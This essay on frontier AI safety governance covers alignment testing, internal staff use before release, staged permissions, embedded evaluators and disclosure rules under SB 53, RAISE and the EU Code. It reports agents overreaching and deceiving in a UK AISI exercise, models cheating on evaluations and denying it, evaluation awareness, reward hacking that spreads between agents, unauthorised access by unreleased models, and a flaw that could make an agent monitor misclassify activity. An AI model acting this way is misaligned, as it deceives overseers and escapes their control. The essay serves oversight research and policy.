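AISI accepts that its own choices helped cause the incident, but its *Incident Report* also records that in some runs the agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Stokel-Walker that companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop such behaviour and still can't. He also pointed out that it has appeared at several developers, so a quirk of one company's training is a poor explanation.

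Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in previous system cards, so alignment tests, though immature, had already found tendencies that later contributed to the incidents. This is good evidence that the tests are worth running, but also a warning that a company can find and document a problem and still release the model.

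Mitchell is right about human error, but this favours the narrow norm less than it may seem to. Customers will also leave internet access on and write faulty prompts, probably more often than a specialist institute does, so a company that sells an agent needs to know how it behaves when its instructions are incomplete. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. A list of known cases can't show how common they are, but this one shows that the problem isn't confined to one badly configured exercise.

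Even evaluators interested only in misuse need to know something about a model's tendencies, because otherwise they can't tell how capable it is or how dangerous it would be in a criminal's hands. A model that cheats can seem more capable than it is, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and one that deliberately underperforms can seem less capable. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models UK AISI examined had cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

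For models that use tools and work unsupervised, the arguments for the broad norm are therefore stronger than those against it. The objections about measurement still limit what the norm should demand. It makes sense to require companies to run alignment tests, let outsiders run their own, and publish the scenarios with the results, but it would be premature to set a legal pass mark.

### Can a clean result support release?

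An alignment evaluation is more useful for stopping a release than for justifying one. If a model repeatedly deceives its users in realistic tests, the company has a concrete problem to fix, even if it doesn't know exactly how often the behaviour would occur in practice. If the model behaves well, it may be well aligned, it may have recognised that it was being tested, or the evaluators may have tried the wrong situations.

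OpenAI has acted on a bad alignment test result at least once. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a launch because of these tests, which is strong evidence that they are mature enough to guide decisions.

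Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November. OpenAI reports there that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean "we are losing ground", because the tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them. The same score is certainly weaker evidence when the model is more aware of being tested, but Mowshowitz's conclusion may be too gloomy, as the newer model might be no worse.

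Companies can combine alignment tests with other evidence, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, with places where more analysis would help. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

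METR puts most weight on capability evaluations, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies, and because evaluators have a better idea of how to test for ability than for tendencies. But these evaluations provide less assurance as models improve, and companies are building more capable models as fast as they can. At some point a company will have to rely on evidence that its model wouldn't do something it plainly could. METR's review suggests that Anthropic, which has published more on the subject than most, doesn't yet have such evidence.

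Most alignment tests also study one agent at a time, but customers increasingly run agents in teams, and testing an agent alone doesn't show how it will behave in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. The rate was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The tasks had automatic checks that an agent could fool, so the percentages won't carry over to every kind of work.

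### Looking inside the model

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, and doesn't write that down, evaluators can look for the suspicion in its internal activity, an approach called interpretability. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes experiments in which Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour had depended on the belief that it was being tested.

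A newer method translates the activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the model under study, one to turn a set of activations into a short text and the other to rebuild the activations from that text alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the text must have kept much of their information. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

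The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the numbers, but doesn't directly reward accuracy. A description could therefore be fluent and partly wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Evaluators can reasonably use such a description as a lead to investigate, but shouldn't treat it as proof.

In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a complete account of how models work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another is that investigators of the recent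 incidents want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its output may not show.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a release decision, the tools can help show whether the model silently recognised an alignment test, which would make a clean result less believable if it did and more believable if it didn't. At present, mostly developers can make that check, because outside evaluators rarely get to see a closed model's activations.

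## Must testing come before a company's own staff use the model?

The first people to use a new model are usually employees of the company that built it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The earliest that any outside evaluator is documented to have received a recent model is four weeks before launch. Even with that much time, an evaluator would have received Mythos Preview at least two weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

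When a company deploys a new model internally, its staff use it to write code and run experiments. They also use it to train, evaluate and monitor other models, often as an agent that works unsupervised for hours. The Seoul commitments don't define "deploying", so a company that takes it to mean public release can use an untested model internally without breaking the commitments.

### What can go wrong before release

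METR described the dangers models can pose before release in a short January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, and Apollo Research followed in April with a longer paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In December, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) listed the dangers as misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous systems. Apollo also worried about companies using AI to speed up AI research where nobody outside could see it.

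A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. By testing the model before staff use it, a company can learn how heavily to guard the weights, though testing won't itself prevent theft. The company needs that information during training, before most testing rules apply.

An insider who wants to misuse a model may find it easier than a customer would, because staff sometimes work with versions that lack the public version's safeguards. But the company knows who its employees are and can log what they do. Maheshwari and colleagues also want companies to report signs of insider risk, but mainly to regulators in confidence.

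The model's own behaviour matters more inside the company because of what it can access there. A customer's agent can access only what the customer connects it to, but an agent at an AI company may be able to read the source code, start training runs and edit the software that monitors other agents. If it cuts corners, it could damage the next model as well as its current task.

Faster research is harder to classify, because the company also wants it. In November 2026 METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). At that rate, six weeks of internal use produces nearly twelve weeks of ordinary progress before the public hears of the model, although older models would have supplied some of the help. Regulators who learn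 about models only at release will be further behind with each release.

### The case for leaving staff use alone

A company can reasonably argue that use by its own staff is the right way to find problems. Staff number a few thousand at most, they understand the technology, and the company can cut off their access at once. Requiring tests before any employee uses the model would also delay access for the people most likely to notice a fault.

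OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then used these failures to build new evaluations and a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying failures like those in the replayed sessions.

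This episode shows that staff use can reveal failures that formal tests miss. But OpenAI had already run its evaluations and limited who could use the model, so the episode isn't evidence that staff use can replace those tests. If every employee had been running the model with wide permissions, the same failures could have done much more damage.

The argument that the company alone bears the risk has also become hard to defend. During 2026, unreleased models at more than one developer harmed outsiders by gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by Britain's AISI in October 2026, concluded that progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI does not seek to impose requirements, but hopes to develop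 practices with the industry that could later inform technical standards.

Others want laws that cover internal use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, calls for safeguards that cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise lists insufficient controls on training and internal deployment among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

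### What SB 53, RAISE and the Code require

Maheshwari and colleagues find that the rules on internal use in California, New York and the European Union all require developers to plan for its risks, carry out the plan, and produce reports on their safeguards and the risks that remain. None of the three sets a general rule that testing must finish before employees start using the model.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring testing before a company's own staff use a model. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law therefore treats starting extensive internal use as a decision that needs evidence. But it doesn't define "extensively",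 and each company writes the framework it must follow.

The same law requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

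Three months is a long time here. Suppose a company's staff use a new model for six weeks before its announcement, as with Mythos Preview, and the start date has nothing to do with the reporting calendar. A quarter has about 91 days and six weeks has 42, so the chance that the whole period falls between two summaries is

(91 − 42) / 91 ≈ 54%.

More often than not, the state would receive no scheduled summary while the model was in use only inside the company.

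New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian approach, with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services as overseer. The EU's Code of Practice works differently, because the AI Act's duties for these models depend on a company placing a model on the European market. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They send their main report on a model to the European Commission's AI Office around the time the model reaches the market, and the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. The AI Office can therefore learn about internal use in some detail, but possibly only after months of such use. A company that never releases the model may not have to send this report.

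Maheshwari and colleagues propose a better trigger. They say a company should write a report arguing that internal use is safe whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model. They designed one format to satisfy all three sets of rules, so the extra work should be modest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a similar legal requirement, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

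Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, supports this but expects disputes over judgment calls, since nobody can yet measure these risks well. That seems right, and it applies equally to decisions about public release.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's written policy used to focus on release. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reached the "High" level of dangerous capability. It also required safeguards during development only if a model reached the more extreme "Critical" level, whether or not the company planned to deploy it. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 with SB 53 and the European Code in mind, states that risk assessment "may" take place during development, which leaves the company free to wait.

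Later events made both documents outdated. In August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

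After a research model gained limited access to the internet, a second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. During that pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so they are a goal and not yet a standard that a model could fail.

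The arrangement that came out of all this appears in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November. It has three stages:

- In research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- In internal deployment, staff use the model, and the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.
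- In external deployment, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This is about as clear a "yes" to testing before staff use as any developer has given. The main weakness is that OpenAI sets the questions and decides whether the answers are good enough. Under the 2025 framework, its leaders could reject recommendations from the internal safeguards advisory group, with a board committee overseeing them. The review is still useful, but it would be more convincing if outsiders could see when management overruled it.

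### Anthropic's 14 days

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it.

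This is considerably narrower than a rule that testing must come before staff use. The quoted wording would let employees use the model on its first day to write product software, search for security holes or draft contracts. It also doesn't require anyone to test the model during the fortnight. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models.

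The 14-day wait leaves only ten working days for testing, half of what the Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks. Amodei recommends an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days, and even 60 days would leave more than eight working weeks. The Straits Times attributes the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's practice to commercial pressure.

Häggström finds the offer of a 14-day wait absurdly small. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the present from a system that nobody can stop, six such waits would delay that system by only 84 days, even on the generous assumption that no progress happens during them. He thinks a company that believes it may be endangering the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states would carry on.

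Lifland describes the effect of the 14-day wait more mildly, as "non-negligible". The AI Futures Project estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These numbers come from a model with very wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the short and long waits is probably more reliable than any single estimate.

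Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but a company with that many to fix had good reason to be careful about which agents it allowed on its network.

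### Can any test come first?

A rule of "test before use" cannot be followed literally, because testing a model requires using it. Tests of dangerous capabilities can also be riskier than ordinary work. An employee might only want help with a spreadsheet, while evaluators may remove the model's safeguards, give it hacking tools and encourage it to cause as much harm as it can.

Several of the incidents of 2026 took place during testing, including the one at UK AISI, which a rule that treated testing as safe and staff use as dangerous would have missed. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations afterwards. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI could then resume most of its evaluation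 work.

Developers should give the model permissions in stages and require evidence before each increase. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one version in detail. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. For a fixed period afterwards, perhaps 10 days at first and rising towards 90, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and the auditor could allow early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency.

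The developer could go on training during the wait. annawang decided against blocking this because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and save up improvements to apply all at once. The wait is therefore less disruptive than it sounds. If a company submits a new checkpoint every day and the wait is 10 days, its staff always have a model to use, but it is 10 days old.

The passage of time doesn't show that a model is ready for the next stage, so each stage also needs some evidence that the model is ready. The table is an invented example of how a company might arrange this.

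| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed testing | A few evaluators | An isolated network with made-up data | Capability results, and signs that the containment works |
| Trial use | 50 volunteers | Copies of real code, nothing live | Alignment tests, and a review of transcripts from real tasks |
| General use | Most employees | Live systems, with limited permissions and monitoring | A record of monitored use, and an outside check of the monitoring |
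| Research on new models | Research teams | Training code and large experiments | – |

Unlike the sealed tests, trial use involves real work, which the model is less likely to treat as a test. It also produces a lot of data. If 50 people each give the model 20 tasks a day for ten working days, that makes 10,000 tasks. If none of them goes seriously wrong, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failure at about 3 in 10,000, assuming that the tasks are independent and that staff would notice any serious failure.

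That would be a good result, but the company would still need to monitor the model. If 5,000 employees then each gave it 20 tasks a day, a failure rate at the upper bound would mean 30 serious failures in 100,000 daily tasks. This is the best reason to keep permissions narrow even after a clean trial.

Companies will complain, correctly, that stages put their researchers behind rivals that skip them. But the delay is most worthwhile when a model's abilities have jumped. In October, METR cautiously agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A jump in abilities would weaken that reassurance. A minor update could reasonably start at the trial stage.

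Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would go much further and let companies do internal research only with models they have already released. The rule would be simple to state, and it would end the long periods in which a company's researchers have a better model than everyone else. But it treats the dangers of public release and internal use as the same. A model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon may be unfit for public release but safe with 50 vetted researchers. The rule would also reward companies for releasing a model sooner than they otherwise would, which conflicts with its purpose of improving safety.

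### Outsiders inside the company

Staged permissions depend on monitors, access controls and staff who act on warnings. An external evaluator who uses a model through an interface can't examine any of these. In a September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in the company's offices and have roughly an employee's access to its internal systems, documents and staff.

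METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. One could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would check that activity. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It is hard to think of a test on a copy of the model that would have found it.

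In the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating an incident that had already occurred during internal testing. They asked how the company had put its data together, and obtained a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

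Both exercises were small. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments that cover at least whether monitors detect harmful behaviour and people respond, whether agents can get round the limits on their permissions, and whether models stay aligned throughout their development. Evaluators should see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the company should give reasons for refusing any request. Serious concerns that the company leaves unresolved should go to its board or a similar body, and eventually to government if that fails.

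An outsider who works in a company's offices will inevitably learn things by accident, and companies worry about protecting their secrets. Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. An evaluator bound by a similar waiting period could pose less risk than the company's own engineers, who may be able to leave for a competitor immediately.

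The legal worry is harder to resolve. Evaluators who find evidence of wrongdoing may have to hand it to a court. In a similar case, a judge ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreed procedures for redaction and for requests from courts, but accept that companies will largely have to tolerate possible embarrassment, because assessments are meant to find problems. A legal requirement would at least expose competitors to the same risk.

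Companies have moved faster on this than on most disputes about testing. Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that embedded evaluators have started work at the company, and proposes that the law require all frontier companies to accept them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

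The shortage of evaluators may soon limit outside testing more than companies' willingness to allow it. METR and Apollo also test models before release, and Charnock and colleagues expect that embedded work may take staff away from that testing. Until there are more qualified people, if a company wants outsiders to examine both its new model and its internal systems, the few organisations that can do this work may have to choose one or the other.

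## What must be disclosed about the tests, and when?

Most people affected by a frontier model will never test it, so they depend on what the company and its evaluators publish, usually in a system card, which some companies call a model card. In 2025 and 2026, several developers published a model's card days or weeks after releasing the model.

### What a company can disclose, and to whom

Suppose a company tests whether its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It could disclose four different things about that test.

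| What the company discloses | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| That testing took place | "We tested the model for biological risk before release." |
| The method | "It answered 48 laboratory questions, three times each, with its safeguards off." |
| The results | "It got 71% right. Biology students got 60%." |
| The effect on the decision | "We had decided to add filters if it beat the students, so we added them before launch." |

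A company that discloses only that it tested a model is asking the public to trust that the testing was adequate. Results are also hard to interpret without the method, because a 71% failure rate with every safeguard on would be much more alarming than the same rate with them off.

The public mostly needs the results and their effect on the decision. A regulator needs all four, including details too dangerous to publish, and needs them before launch if it is to influence the launch. Other evaluators need the method to look for mistakes and repeat the test on other models. Several developers already share many such details privately with government institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), but public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

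### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about safety testing. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". A longer report appeared in late June.

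In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester along with the exact dates of testing. On 7 July, a British minister had answered a parliamentary question about Google's compliance by saying that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers, including Google DeepMind (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

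Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

The danger from a model depends on who can use it, and anyone could use Google's experimental version from 25 March. Google's position makes sense if deployment means the release of a finished product, because the card and the institute's testing both came before that release. An experimental version may also change within weeks, so a full report on it would soon be out of date. But Google could have published a short card on 25 March and the long report in June.

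OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 that spring. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That is a reasonable argument for a short report, but readers would still need the scores that show GPT-4.1 is weaker.

xAI disclosed even less about Grok 4 in July 2025. It said that it had run internal evaluations but gave no details, and it released the model without a system card, as Fortune (2025) reported. Readers therefore learned that testing had taken place and nothing else.

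### What California requires

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could argue that an experimental release is an evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if anyone could use the model for any purpose.

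Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and the results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework.

A company can put all this in its system card. The law covers whether testing took place and its results, but it requires only summaries. It doesn't expressly require the company to describe its methods or explain why it went ahead with the release. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent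 audits.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only incidents that involve weapons, unsupervised crime or loss of control and that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer wouldn't have to report that its model often cheats on tasks unless the developer thought the cheating could contribute to such an incident.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full reporting duty, and much less for the largest. The bigger deterrent may be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because a company can be penalized for what its published report says. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

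The report can appear at launch, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. A staged release can give them some time. OpenAI wrote a system card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which began on 26 June 2026, and released the model to everyone on 9 July. Outsiders may therefore have had almost two weeks to read about the tests before they could use the model.

### Late reports in 2026

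SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch, and the company revised it on 20 July. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53 by not publishing a transparency report with the model. In its safety framework, last updated in December 2025, xAI (2025) said the framework complied with the law. But the law requires both a framework and a timely report, so complying with one requirement doesn't excuse missing the other.

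The Midas Project's case looks strong if SpaceXAI published nothing else on launch day. SB 53 doesn't specify a format, so a web page with the required summaries would have been enough. The law had already led to one dispute in February, when OpenAI rejected a watchdog's accusation that it had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

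Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The same day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it announced that its results "demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured", but gave no scores. The full account, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April and is less flattering. Without safeguards, the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Automated attackers that adapted over several turns broke its safeguards 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

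Meta's short announcement wasn't necessarily misleading, since the model's safeguards did well on other measures, including refusals of questions about chemical and biological weapons. But a reader on 8 April could not have judged from the word "strong" how well the safeguards performed. Meta did better with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, whose report is dated 9 July, the day of the launch (Meta, 2026).

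Publishing no safety results is a much bigger problem than publishing them late. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately. The count also goes back to 2021, before most companies anywhere published such results, so the 3.6% figure is weak evidence of how these companies treat their strongest recent models.

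### What the EU's AI Office sees

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to disclose far more to the regulator than to the public. They must send the European Commission's AI Office a full report by the time a model reaches the European market. They may send it up to 15 business days later if they have already sent an interim report justifying the release and the Office thinks they are acting in good faith.

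The full report covers all four kinds of disclosure. The company must explain how it ran each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities and what the results were. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can examine some of the evidence themselves. It must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what would change its mind, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company must also give the Office any available reports from those evaluators.

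Companies have to give the public a summary at most, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is as safe as one already assessed.

This division is sensible for dangerous details, which are useful to officials but not to the public. It works less well for the reasons behind a release. If a company explains to the AI Office why it accepted a risk, and the Office privately agrees, people exposed to the risk can't tell whether anyone challenged the explanation.

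### Who decides what evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator usually needs the company's permission to publish findings from pre-release testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described the terms at eight developers in a November 2025 indicator. Anthropic's evaluators may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements cover the pre-release testing period, and its evaluators need approval to publish anything from it. They can publish without approval if they independently tested the released version.

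OpenAI's rule lets evaluators freely report what they discover using the public product, as any customer could. Results that depended on special access, such as a helpful-only version or the model's full written reasoning, usually date from before release, and OpenAI can refuse permission to publish those. OpenAI also decides which parts of an evaluator's report appear in its system card, though it asks evaluators to check its summary for factual errors. METR published its own full report on GPT-5, so the approval process doesn't always keep evaluators from publishing their findings.

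Google DeepMind kept more control over the outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro and didn't name the organisations involved. These organisations chose their own methods and gave Google their analyses and raw data, but Google's experts rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports. An evaluator who disagreed with a rating would have had no obvious way to tell the public.

Companies need to review evaluators' reports, because evaluators can reveal a secret by accident or misunderstand how the model works. But a company could limit its review to errors, trade secrets and dangerous details, and let the evaluator state publicly whether the redactions would change a reader's conclusions. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts part of its own report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Companies could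 put a similar clause in evaluators' contracts.

Such a statement matters because the missing material may be one-sided. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples withheld from the public version.

Government testers don't have a company's commercial motives, but they also withhold a lot. In 2024 the British government declined to tell Parliament which models its institute was testing, though the institute has since published detailed results for some, including GPT-6 Astra. The US administration hasn't published the framework for its own testing. Both governments rely on companies to provide models voluntarily, so they have a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies.

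### What only the companies can confirm

Little of this information is public. The Future of Life Institute's indicator cites no published evidence of external safety testing for five of the eight developers it covers. The entries for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max read "Not Mentioned", and those for xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai cite only the companies' replies to the institute's survey. Google DeepMind's entry relies partly on its survey reply.

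Survey replies about outside testing are hard to verify when the developer doesn't name its evaluators. xAI reported that outsiders had a helpful-only version of its model and that the longest access lasted more than five weeks, compared with two to three weeks at OpenAI and three to five at Google DeepMind. But xAI didn't name any evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether this is true. Z.ai did name its tester, a research academy under China's industry ministry that it said had examined "general safety issues", so others can at least ask the academy.

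Survey answers are still worth collecting because they let companies describe good practice they never wrote up, and because a false answer could embarrass them later. The indicator also records some unflattering facts, including that outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. But the survey can't replace a published report with named evaluators, because usually only the person who wrote a reply can confirm it.

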